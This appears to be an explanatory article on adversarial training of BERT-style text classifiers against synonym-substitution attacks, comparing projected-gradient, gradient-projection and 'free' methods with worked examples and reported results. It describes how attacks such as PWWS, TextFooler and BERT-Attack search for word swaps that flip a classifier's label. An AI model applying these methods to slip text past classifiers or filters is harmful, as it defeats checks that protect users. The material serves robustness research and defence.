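# Adversarial training of language models against synonym attacks: projected-gradient, gradient-projection and "free" methods compared

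## What is a synonym attack, and what does it mean to train against one?

A synonym attack changes a language model's answer by replacing a few words of a text with near-synonyms, so that a person reading the altered text would still give the original answer. Adversarial training defends against such attacks by training the model on inputs altered to raise its error as far as the permitted changes allow. Both ideas come from image recognition, where researchers found in 2013 and 2014 that tiny changes to pixel values could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Work on text increased from 2018, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) found that most published defences use adversarial training in some form. The experiments mostly concern classifiers, which pick one label from a short list, such as positive or negative for a film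 review, or one of four topics for a news item. The usual target is BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Its base version has 110 million parameters, very small by 2026 standards.

One film review in the IMDB collection opens with "Ah man this movie was funny as hell, yet strange" and ends by highly recommending the film. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) gave the review to a recurrent neural network, an older kind of text model, which labelled it positive with 96.7% confidence. When they changed only the word "funny" to "laughable", the network labelled the review negative with 74.8% confidence. "Laughable" is more scornful than "funny", and researchers disagree about how often such replacements preserve meaning, but anyone who read as far as the recommendation would still see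 that the review is positive.

### Embeddings, loss and gradients

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first looks up each word or word piece in a table of vectors. Each vector is called an embedding and is typically a few hundred numbers long. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have embeddings that are close together. The network uses the embeddings to calculate a probability for every label.

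The loss is a number that measures how wrong those probabilities are. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. For the review above, the loss rose from about 0.03 to about 1.38 when the replacement lowered the probability of "positive" to 25%.

The gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss would rise if each number used to calculate it increased slightly. Ordinary training lowers the loss by moving the model's parameters against the gradient with respect to those parameters, while an attack can raise the loss by moving the embeddings along the gradient with respect to the embeddings. One forward-backward pass, meaning one run forwards through the network and one backwards, can compute both gradients.

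With images, an attacker needs little more than this, because a picture with slightly different pixel values is still a picture. But in text, a vector a short distance from the embedding of "funny" is usually not the embedding of any word, so an attacker who wants a website to accept the altered text has to pick from a finite list of words.

### Where the synonyms come from

A word's synonym set is the list of replacements that the attacker allows for it. The simplest source is a thesaurus. Ren and colleagues used WordNet, a large lexical database of English. They also allowed replacements that a thesaurus would not list, swapping a name for another of the same type, such as one place name for another.

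Word vectors give longer lists, since the attacker can take whichever words lie nearest. Ordinary vectors are unsafe for this because antonyms appear in similar contexts and so can end up close together. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) noted in *TextBugger* that some vector sets put "better" next to "worst", a swap that would reverse a review's meaning for human readers too. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted vectors (Mrkšić and colleagues, 2016), which keep antonyms apart.

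In this literature, a word's synonyms are the words on an attack's list of allowed substitutes, and attacks that use the same word vectors can build that list differently. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) took up to eight neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 and kept the four that a separate language model rated most plausible in the sentence. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) took up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, then dropped any that had a different part of speech or that made the whole sentence too different from the original, as measured by an automatic similarity score.

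A third source is a masked language model, which is trained to guess missing words from their context. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used BERT to propose replacements. They left the original word visible because a model filling the gap in "I like the ___" will suggest "dog" as readily as "cat". For sentiment tasks, they also had to filter out antonyms with a dictionary, since BERT's guesses do not distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

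Defenders who train on synonyms also need a synonym list, which may differ from the attacker's. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defences, deliberately used different lists for the two sides. The attackers' list was based on counter-fitted word vectors and the defenders' on ordinary ones. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers' list, which included 73% of the defenders' synonyms for those words.

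### Searching for a combination that works

Suppose a text has ten replaceable words with eight synonyms each. Every position then has nine options, counting the original word, and the number of possible texts is

$$9^{10} = 3{,}486{,}784{,}401,$$

about 3.5 billion. At a thousand texts a second, checking them all would take some 40 days, for one short review.

Most attacks avoid this by working greedily. They first rank the words by how far the model's confidence in the correct label drops when each word is removed. Then they go down the ranking one word at a time, try each word's synonyms, keep the most damaging one and stop as soon as the predicted label changes. In the example this takes at most 10 queries for the ranking and 80 for the replacements. The ranking makes the attack much more effective. When Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words instead, at the same rate, BERT's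 accuracy under attack on the AG News topic dataset was 80.8% rather than 12.5%.

*TextAttack* (2020) describes a software library that builds each attack from separate parts: a goal, a source of replacements, a set of constraints and a search method. Many named attacks differ in only some of these parts. Most are black-box attacks, which send texts to the model and read its confidence scores. White-box attacks also use the model's gradients.

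Ren and colleagues' attack is called **probability weighted word saliency (PWWS)**. For each word, it finds the WordNet synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label, then ranks the words by that drop multiplied by a weight for how much the original word mattered. On IMDB reviews, it cut one recurrent network's accuracy from 84.9% to 2.0% by replacing 3.4% of the words.

**The genetic attacks** keep many altered versions of the text at once. The attack by Alzantot and colleagues keeps 60 and runs for up to 20 generations. In each generation it combines pairs of versions, favoring the most damaging, by taking each word at random from one of the two, and then replaces one more word in the result. An improved attack from 2019 can change the same position more than once.

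**TextFooler**, by Jin and colleagues, ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, then finds replacements using counter-fitted vectors and the filters described above. If several replacements change the predicted label, it keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original.

**TextBugger**, which has white-box and black-box versions, changes an important word in one of five ways: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a letter with a look-alike character, or replacing the whole word with one that has a similar embedding. Only the last is a synonym replacement, so a score against the full attack also measures resistance to typing errors.

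**BERT-Attack** ranks words by masking them and takes its replacements from BERT's predictions. It gets candidates for the whole text from one forward pass, so the attacker doesn't need to run a language-model check on every attempt.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced **GBDA**, the gradient-based distributional attack, which is white-box and doesn't use a synonym list. It gives every vocabulary entry a probability at each position in the text, adjusts those probabilities by gradient descent, with penalties for clumsy language and changes in meaning, and then samples texts from them. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%.

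The BERT-Attack paper compares three of these attacks on fine-tuned BERT classifiers:

| Attack | IMDB: accuracy under attack | IMDB: queries per text | AG News: accuracy under attack | AG News: queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | – | 94.2% | – |
| Genetic (2018) | 45.7% | 6,493 | 51% | 3,495 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 1,134 | 12.5% | 357 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 454 | 10.6% | 213 |

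The genetic attack looks weak in this table and needs many queries, but its synonym lists were much shorter than TextFooler's, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the search method. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared the improved genetic attack with PWWS and three other attacks on three older networks and three datasets. The improved genetic attack left the lowest accuracy in all nine cases. A wider search can find combinations of synonyms that a greedy one misses. The gain may not justify the extra queries, and *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) argues in its subtitle that simple heuristics suffice.

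### The objective of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training texts small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the average loss small even after somebody has made the worst permitted change to each text. In symbols,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $f_\theta$ for the model, $x$ for a training text with correct label $y$, $L$ for the loss, and $A(x)$ for the set of permitted versions of $x$. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so each method amounts to a different way of approximating it, and to a different choice of $A(x)$.

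In continuous adversarial training, $A(x)$ contains shifted embeddings. If $X$ is the list of embeddings for the text, the model trains on $X + \delta$, where the perturbation $\delta$ can be any shift shorter than a limit $\varepsilon$. Using gradients, the method finds a damaging $\delta$ in a few passes, and it needs no synonym list. However, $X + \delta$ doesn't correspond to any readable text, so only experiments can show whether training on it helps against real word replacements.

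In discrete adversarial training, $A(x)$ contains real texts, one for every combination of words from the synonym sets, so the model trains on the kind of input an attacker would send. But the developer has to search the same very large number of combinations as the attacker, for every text in the training set and, ideally, again each time the parameters change.

Early experiments with discrete attacks skipped that repetition and got poor results. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a finished sentiment model, added 1,000 of the resulting texts to its training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of those 1,000 texts correctly but was no harder to attack on the test set. Jin and colleagues did the same with TextFooler's output and raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results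 to stale examples, because texts that fooled the old parameters are no longer the worst case for the new ones, and slow attacks cannot generate enough replacements. That explanation fits the objective, in which the inner maximum changes with $\theta$.

Neither kind of training guarantees that a model will resist changes the search did not try. Proving that it resists every replacement from a stated synonym set, which is called certified robustness, requires other methods.

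### How researchers measure robustness

The benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues uses four measures, and most other papers report some of them.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test texts that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack, so texts it misclassified from the start also count as errors. Query count is the average number of times the attack queries the model, so a higher count means the attack took more work.

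Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack changes the model's prediction. The benchmark's figures imply that it counts only texts the model classified correctly before the attack. Plain BERT's accuracy on AG News fell from 94.5% on clean texts to 19.1% under TextFooler, a loss of 75.4 points. Dividing that loss by 94.5 gives 79.8%, close to the benchmark's reported success rate of 79.6%. Lower clean accuracy can therefore make a model look more robust on this measure. Two defences in the same comparison had accuracies under attack of 28.7% and 28.2%, but the one with 28.2% had the lower attack success rate because its clean accuracy was lower.

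Accuracy under attack also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 12.5% in the original paper and to 19.1% in the benchmark, which allowed at most 30% of the words to be replaced and limited the number of queries. The models and test samples also differed, so these limits may not explain the whole gap. Results from different papers are rarely comparable, even when the attack has the same name.

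Then there is sampling error. Attacks are slow, so researchers usually run them on a few hundred or a thousand test texts. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ randomly drawn texts, the 95% margin is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 88% on 200 texts, which have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. An accuracy of 46% on 1,000 texts, typical of the better results in the benchmark, has a margin of about 3.1 points. The genetic attack's 45.7% on IMDB in the table above rests on only 50 texts, so its margin is close to 14 points. Comparisons between two defences tested on separate samples are less precise. To exceed sampling error, the gap between them must be more than about 4.4 points at 46% on 1,000 texts each, or 6.4 points at 88% on 200 each. Testing both defences on the same texts usually narrows the margin. These figures do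 not account for random variation between training runs, which can also shift results.

### "Projection" and "free"

Projected gradient descent (PGD) and gradient projection use the word "projection" for different operations. PGD builds a continuous perturbation in steps. Each ascent step moves the perturbation along the gradient, and if the result is longer than the limit $\varepsilon$, the projection moves it back to the nearest permitted point. For example, if an embedding has two numbers and the gradient is $(3, 4)$, a step of length 1 from zero gives the perturbation $(0.6, 0.8)$. With a limit of 0.5, the projection shrinks this to $(0.3, 0.4)$.

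The fast gradient projection method (FGPM), the attack that Wang and colleagues designed for discrete training, scores each candidate synonym by the dot product of the gradient and the shift from the old word's embedding to the new one's. This equals how far the replacement moves in the gradient's direction, multiplied by the gradient's length. With the same gradient, $(3, 4)$, a synonym with a shift of $(0.4, 0.1)$ scores $3 \times 0.4 + 4 \times 0.1 = 1.6$, and one with a shift of $(-0.2, 0.3)$ scores 0.6. FGPM picks the synonym that scores 1.6. The result is a real word, and the method has no step that pulls an embedding back into an allowed region.

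"Free" adversarial training is named for the computation it saves. Each ascent step needs a backward pass to compute the gradient for the embeddings, and the same pass can also compute the gradient for the model's parameters. Standard PGD training uses only the embedding gradient while it builds the perturbation, whereas "free" methods also use the parameter gradients from those steps to update the model. This still requires more computation than training without perturbations, and the name does not imply anything about accuracy on clean text or under attack.

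## How does projected-gradient training work on word embeddings?

Researchers first shifted the embeddings of text models to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained a recurrent network on film reviews and on copies of those reviews whose embeddings they had shifted to raise the loss. They wrote that the method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", since a shifted embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably can't access the embedding layer. Projected-gradient training repeats their single step several times. Its value against synonym attacks depends largely on how far those steps move the embeddings.

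### A single step

Put the embeddings of a text end to end to make one long vector $X$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $X$. The perturbation used by Miyato and colleagues is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $\lVert g\rVert$ is the gradient's length. This shift points along the gradient and is exactly $\varepsilon$ long. If the loss rose in a straight line, no other shift of that length would do more damage, and the loss on the perturbed text would be

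$$L(X+\delta)\approx L(X)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert.$$

Training on perturbed texts therefore favors a small gradient, meaning a loss that is flat around each text. This could also reduce the effect of a synonym replacement, because a replacement that shifts the embeddings by $\Delta$ changes the loss by about $g\cdot\Delta$, which cannot exceed $\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$. But both formulas assume that the loss is linear, and a synonym may lie well outside the region where that is a good approximation.

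On IMDB, the network misclassified 7.39% of the 25,000 test reviews after ordinary training, 7.20% after training with random shifts and 6.21% after training with shifts along the gradient. Random shifts help less because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random shift is almost perpendicular to the gradient and hardly changes the loss. A variant called virtual adversarial training uses the shift that most changes the model's prediction. Finding that shift doesn't require the correct label, so the network can also train on unlabelled reviews. This variant reduced the error to 5.91%.

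Adversarial training also rearranged the embeddings. "Bad" was the third-nearest neighbor of "good" after ordinary training, but the nineteenth after adversarial training. "Laughable", the word that flipped the film review quoted earlier, moved into the ten nearest neighbors of "bad". That suits a sentiment classifier, but it would do little to make the swap from "funny" to "laughable" less damaging.

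A network can get around a fixed $\varepsilon$ by making its embeddings so long that a shift of length $\varepsilon$ no longer matters. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings so that each coordinate had a mean of zero and a variance of one. Their IMDB embeddings had 256 coordinates, which gives a typical length of $\sqrt{256}=16$. The limit of 5.0 that worked well for them applied to a whole review, so each word usually moved by less than that. This limit can't be compared directly with limits for models whose embeddings are about one unit long.

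### Several steps and a projection

A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, but the gradient changes as the embeddings move. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on perturbations built in several smaller steps, with a fresh gradient at each one. Their steps used only the sign of each number in the gradient. The usual version for text, which Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) set out in *FreeLB*, divides the gradient by its length instead. With $K$ ascent steps, it works as follows:

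1. Look up the embeddings $X$ and choose a small random perturbation $\delta_0$.
2. Run a forward-backward pass on $X+\delta_t$ to get the gradient $g_t$ of the loss with respect to the perturbation.
3. Move the perturbation a distance $\alpha$ along that gradient. If the result is longer than $\varepsilon$, shrink it to length $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $K$ ascent steps.
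5. Run one more forward-backward pass on $X+\delta_K$ and use its parameter gradient to update the model.

In symbols, the third step is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\!\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection. The length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squares of every number in the perturbation, over all the words at once. The whole procedure takes $K+1$ passes for each update, against one in ordinary training. Only the embeddings of words or word pieces move. The vectors that tell the model where each word stands in the text stay as they were.

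Suppose the text has a single embedding with two numbers, the limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.3 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the perturbation starts at zero. The first gradient is $(3,4)$, with length 5. Dividing by 5 and multiplying by 0.3 gives the perturbation

$$\delta_1=(0.18,\ 0.24),$$

which has length 0.3 and needs no projection. At this new point the gradient is $(4,3)$, so the next step adds $(0.24, 0.18)$ and reaches $(0.42, 0.42)$. That is 0.594 long, over the limit. Multiplying both numbers by $0.5/0.594$ gives

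$$\delta_2=(0.354,\ 0.354).$$

The model then trains on the embedding shifted by $\delta_2$. A single step of length 0.5 would have ended at $(0.3, 0.4)$, because it would not have accounted for the change in the gradient's direction.

The permitted perturbations fill a circle in this example. For a 44-word text in BERT, they fill a ball in 30,000 or more dimensions. Inside the ball, each step follows the gradient. At the surface, the projection cancels the outward part of the step and leaves the sideways part. If the gradient were $(4,3)$ again, a third step would reach $(0.594, 0.534)$ and the projection would bring it back to $(0.372, 0.334)$, moving the perturbation slightly round the circle. It would stop moving once the gradient pointed straight outwards.

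Dividing by the gradient's length keeps the step size constant. For example, gradients of $(0.003, 0.004)$ and $(3,4)$ produce the same step. Without the division, the perturbation would barely move when the model is already confident of the right answer, because the gradient is then tiny.

PGD can find the worst shift in a small ball fairly reliably if it runs for long enough. Zhu and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, limiting the shift to 1% of the length of the text's embeddings. Runs from 100 random starts converged to almost the same loss. In training, they could run only two or three steps. They also used 2,000-step PGD to measure how flat the loss was after training around texts that every model classified correctly. On MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, PGD training cut the median worst-case rise in the loss from 0.0102 to 0.0057. On CoLA, which tests whether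 models can spot ungrammatical sentences, the rise was about 20 times as large after PGD training as after ordinary training, and the loss on unmodified sentences was higher too. So training with a few ascent steps doesn't always flatten the loss as the theory requires, even for continuous perturbations.

### A small shift for every word

The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the text as a whole. If $n$ words share it evenly, each can move by

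$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt n},$$

because the squares of the individual shifts have to add up to no more than $\varepsilon^2$. Zhu and colleagues chose limits between 0.15 and 0.6 for eight of their tasks. At 0.6, each word of an average AG News text of 44 words could move by 0.09, and each word of an average IMDB review of 208 words by 0.04. The actual division is rarely even, since words with larger gradients move further, but no single word can move by more than $\varepsilon$.

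A synonym attack leaves most words where they are and moves a few of them a long way. How far depends on the spacing of the embeddings, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured for BERT in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*:

| Word's rank by frequency | Mean length of the embedding | Mean distance to the three nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
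| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Beyond 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 |

Even if the largest limit, 0.6, were spent entirely on shifting one word, that word would usually fall short of its nearest neighbors, which need not be synonyms. Under the 30% cap in the benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues, an attacker could replace about 13 words of an average AG News text. Thirteen shifts of 1.16 each have a total length of $\sqrt{13}\times1.16\approx4.2$, seven times the limit. The comparison is rough because Zhu and colleagues tuned their limits for RoBERTa, whose embeddings may be spaced differently, and because the table gives averages, while some pairs of words lie much closer together.

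Work on other small models is consistent with this. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the distance from each of the 30,522 word pieces in BERT-tiny to its nearest neighbor, measured as the largest change in any one coordinate. The median is 0.106 and the minimum is 0.030, while the paper's perturbations are no larger than 0.002. In a toy classifier, *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses a limit smaller than the average distance between a word and a misspelling of it. Both papers aim to prove properties of a model rather than train it, which favors small limits. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports a more direct check on perturbations used in training. Replacing each shifted embedding with the closest word piece recovered the original text.

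The limit $\varepsilon$ may not constrain the perturbation at all. Zhu and colleagues draw each number of the random start uniformly between $-\varepsilon/\sqrt N$ and $\varepsilon/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is how many numbers the perturbation contains. That makes the start about $\varepsilon/\sqrt3$ long, or 0.35 for a limit of 0.6. For SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, they used that limit with two steps of 0.1. The start and steps together come to at most 0.55, so the projection never changes the perturbation, and only the 0.2 covered by the steps follows the gradient. Li, Xu and colleagues point out that without a projection, the step size and the number of steps set the maximum length. They give 0.01 as a typical value of $\varepsilon$ and cite Zhu and colleagues, who list it for only one task. Their own experiments, covered in a later section, suggest that larger perturbations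 defend better, up to a point.

### Is the embedding attacker stronger?

Zhu and colleagues call their embedding adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can make changes to embeddings that no edit could produce. For an attacker with no size limit, this is true: anyone who can set the embeddings to any value can set them to those of a synonym. But PGD training uses a limit, and then the claim holds only if every text the attacker could send lies inside the ball. Writing $e(w)$ for the embedding of a word, the condition is

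$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert e(w_i')-e(w_i)\rVert^2\le\varepsilon^2$$

for every permitted set of replacements $w_1',\dots,w_n'$. When it holds, the worst loss in the ball is at least as high as the worst loss over all the altered texts. With the BERT distances above, replacing just one moderately common word with a near neighbor would typically require a limit of 1.16, about twice the largest that Zhu and colleagues used. And having the synonyms inside the ball would not be enough. The search would also have to find points in the ball as damaging as those synonyms, which two or three short steps may fail to do.

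Enlarging the ball to a radius of 4.2 would cover the 13 replacements in the AG News example, but it would also let PGD apply the entire perturbation to a single word and move it far past its neighbors. Some of those neighbors are antonyms, as "good" and "bad" were in the network of Miyato and colleagues, and a model trained to give the same answer for both is learning something false. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2021) argues that a training region should contain every allowed replacement and otherwise be as small as possible, because a loose region produces needlessly complicated perturbations that hinder learning. A ball around the original text that contains every replacement is far larger than necessary.

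A developer also cannot work out the right radius from the attacker's synonym list. Wang and colleagues count two words as synonyms if their counter-fitted vectors are within 0.5 of each other, but the same two words can be any distance apart in BERT's embeddings.

Training with small perturbations may still help against synonym attacks. Flattening the loss close to a text may also flatten it further out, and the benchmark found that PGD training made BERT harder to attack. But this was an experimental finding about particular attacks, and it does not follow from the attacker being stronger in training than in use.

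### Setting the limits word by word

Li and Qiu (2020) propose token-aware virtual adversarial training (*TAVAT*) to correct what they see as two flaws in ordinary PGD on text. First, PGD starts from fresh random noise each time, although the same word appears in many texts and may need a similar shift in all of them. Second, it sets one limit for the whole text, regardless of which words matter to the task.

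A table that stores one perturbation for every entry in the model's vocabulary replaces the random start. When a word appears in a training text, its perturbation $\eta_i$ starts from the stored value, and the value after the last ascent step goes back into the table. A word's perturbation can therefore build up over many texts, even though each text gets only a few steps.

To vary the limits, they give each word a scaling factor, which is the length of its perturbation divided by the length of the longest one in the text:

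$$n_i=\frac{\lVert\eta_i\rVert}{\max_j\lVert\eta_j\rVert},\qquad \eta_i\leftarrow n_i\left(\eta_i+\alpha\,\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right).$$

Suppose two words have perturbations of length 0.20 and 0.05, the step size is 0.1, and both gradients point the same way as the existing perturbations. The scaling factors are 1 and 0.25. The first word's perturbation grows to 0.30, while the second's grows to 0.15 and is then scaled down to 0.0375. The first perturbation was four times as long as the second and is now eight times as long. Finally, the method projects all the word perturbations jointly back within $\varepsilon$ and adds an ordinary PGD perturbation with its own limit of $\varepsilon$.

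Li and Qiu say that this gives more room to words with larger gradients. The published formula does so only indirectly, because it divides each word's gradient by the gradient's norm. A word's perturbation grows when its gradient keeps pointing in much the same direction. Either way, the room a word gets doesn't depend on how far away its synonyms are, so the method divides the perturbation ball differently among words but doesn't fit it to the synonym attack.

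On RTE, a small dataset where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the stored perturbations alone raised accuracy on unmodified text from 70.0% to 72.5%, word-level scaling alone raised it to 73.0%, and both together raised it to 74.0%. The evidence on attacks is more limited. In one test with TextFooler on IMDB, TAVAT raised BERT's accuracy under attack only from 13.6% to 15.8%, though the attack needed almost twice as many queries and had to replace 17.3% of the words rather than 6.1%. The TAVAT model's clean accuracy in that test was 98.9%, compared with 95.7% on IMDB elsewhere in the paper, so the test texts may have been unusually easy.

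A simpler option is to put a separate ball around each word, so that the perturbation allowed per word doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) did this for larger models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes ten-step PGD on GPT-2, a small 2019 text generator, giving each word piece a radius of 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. Tying the radius to embedding length also closes the loophole that Miyato and colleagues worried about. But in BERT the nearest neighbors are 80% to 95% of an embedding's length away, and if GPT-2's spacing is even roughly similar, these balls don't reach the nearest neighbors either.

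### Dropout changes the target between steps

Researchers normally fine-tune models such as BERT and RoBERTa with dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero on each forward pass so that the model doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Each selection, or mask, in effect produces a slightly different network. PGD makes several passes for each update, and if every pass draws a new mask, each ascent step uses the gradient of a different network. In the worked example, the gradient turned from $(3,4)$ to $(4,3)$. With dropout on, part of such a turn could come from the new mask, so the next step would partly follow noise. The final perturbation then combines steps computed on several networks and may not be close to the worst case for the one that the update changes.

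Developers can turn dropout off, which Zhu and colleagues note is usual in adversarial training. They instead draw one dropout mask for each batch of texts and reuse it at every step. They tested this on RoBERTa-large with FreeLB, their "free" variant of PGD. Reusing the mask raised the median score over five runs from 87.14 to 88.13 on RTE, from 69.31 to 71.12 on CoLA and from 90.93 to 91.42 on MRPC. The gains on RTE and MRPC were about as large as the variation between runs, so only the CoLA gain is clearly distinguishable from noise. Reusing the mask should matter more for robustness, because it makes the perturbations more damaging to the network being trained, but these experiments used unmodified text and did not include a synonym attack.

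## How do "free" and single-step methods cut the cost, and what do they give up?

PGD training uses only the last of its $K+1$ passes to update the model. "Free" methods train the model on the earlier passes as well, while single-step methods skip most of them. Both ideas began with image classifiers, where training on perturbed data could take days.

### FreeAT: one pass for both updates

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a "free" method called FreeAT. After each pass on a batch of perturbed images, it updates the perturbation and the model at the same time. Each pass gives only one ascent step, so FreeAT repeats each batch $m$ times before moving to the next. To keep the total number of passes the same, it divides the number of epochs, or runs through the training data, by $m$. With $m=8$, a 200-epoch run becomes 25 epochs with eight passes per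 image, so each image still gets 200 passes.

Shafahi and colleagues tested FreeAT on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They attacked the trained classifiers with 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| FreeAT, $m=2$ | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| FreeAT, $m=8$ | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
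| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

FreeAT with $m=8$ matched PGD's accuracy under attack with about a seventh of the training time. Its clean accuracy was 9 points lower than with ordinary training, but PGD lost nearly as much. Repeating each batch, as FreeAT does, explains little of this loss, since ordinary training with each batch repeated 16 times still had higher clean accuracy than PGD.

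FreeAT is "free" only in comparison with a long ordinary training run. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that FreeAT still needed more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, while ordinary training can finish in minutes. The method is also harder to use with BERT, because fine-tuning is short. In the experiments described below, ordinary fine-tuning lasted ten epochs, and dividing that by eight would leave about one pass through the texts.

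FreeAT also starts each batch from the previous batch's perturbation. *SORA* (2026), which still uses FreeAT as a baseline for image training, links this to the existence of universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a classifier on many images. In text, the fifth word of one review has no particular connection to the fifth word of the next, so a perturbation carried over is probably little better than a random start.

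The updates in FreeAT are also slightly out of date, a problem that Zhu and colleagues call stale gradients. At each pass, the method computes the gradients for the model and the perturbation from their old values, then updates both, so neither update accounts for the change in the other.

For example, suppose the embedding gradient is $(3,4)$ before the model's update and $(4,3)$ after it. A step of length 0.5 along the old gradient gives the perturbation $(0.3, 0.4)$, which raises the updated model's loss by about

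$$4\times0.3+3\times0.4=2.4.$$

The best perturbation of that length, $(0.4, 0.3)$, would raise it by 2.5, so using the stale gradient loses only 4% of the possible increase here. The shortfall grows as the gradient turns further, and at a right angle the step would gain nothing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that large steps make the problem worse, but they did not measure this directly. One of their five FreeAT runs on RTE failed to converge, but so did one of five PGD runs on another dataset, so this doesn't show that staleness caused the failure.

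### YOPO: extra steps through the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, looked for cheaper ascent steps. A perturbation enters the network at the first layer and affects the later layers only through that layer's output. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\delta L = p\cdot\frac{\partial f_0(X+\delta)}{\partial\delta},$$

where $f_0$ is the first layer and $p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. Computing $p$ takes a pass through the whole network, but the other factor involves only the first layer.

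Their method, YOPO, computes $p$ once and holds it fixed for $n$ ascent steps, then repeats this $m$ times. YOPO-5-3 therefore takes 15 ascent steps with only five full passes. YOPO adds up the parameter gradients from the full passes and updates the model once at the end of the batch. Zhang and colleagues prefer this to FreeAT's repeated updates because training usually uses momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. They warn that building up momentum over several versions of the same images causes serious overfitting.

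Training a larger CIFAR-10 classifier with ten-step PGD took 2,713 minutes, and the classifier reached 47.0% accuracy under attack. YOPO-5-3 took 476 minutes and reached 48.0%. FreeAT matched PGD's 47.0% in 667 minutes, nearly three times the 233 minutes for ordinary training. When Shafahi and colleagues used the same type of network and batch size as YOPO, FreeAT also reached 48.0%, so FreeAT and YOPO seem about equally robust on images.

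Zhu and colleagues doubt that YOPO's extra steps work as separate steps. If the first layer is linear, as it was in the image classifiers, its derivative is constant. Because $p$ is also fixed, all $n$ steps point in the same direction and amount to one step that is $n$ times as long. To give the method a fairer test on RoBERTa-large, they treated everything up to the end of the first transformer block as the first layer. The model has 24 blocks, so each extra step takes very roughly 4% of the computation of a full pass. The extra steps still brought no benefit on unmodified text, where YOPO's median scores on three tasks were slightly below those of their own method, FreeLB.

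### FreeLB: several passes, one update

FreeLB stands for "free large-batch". It uses every pass to train the model, as FreeAT does, but leaves the model unchanged until it has finished with the batch. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Choose a small random perturbation $\delta_0$ and set a running total for the parameter gradient to zero.
2. Run a forward-backward pass on the perturbed embeddings, and add $1/K$ of the parameter gradient to the total.
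3. Use the embedding gradient from the same pass to take an ascent step, then project the perturbation back inside the limit $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $K$ passes.
5. Update the model once, using the total.

With a learning rate of $\tau$, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,\frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y\big).$$

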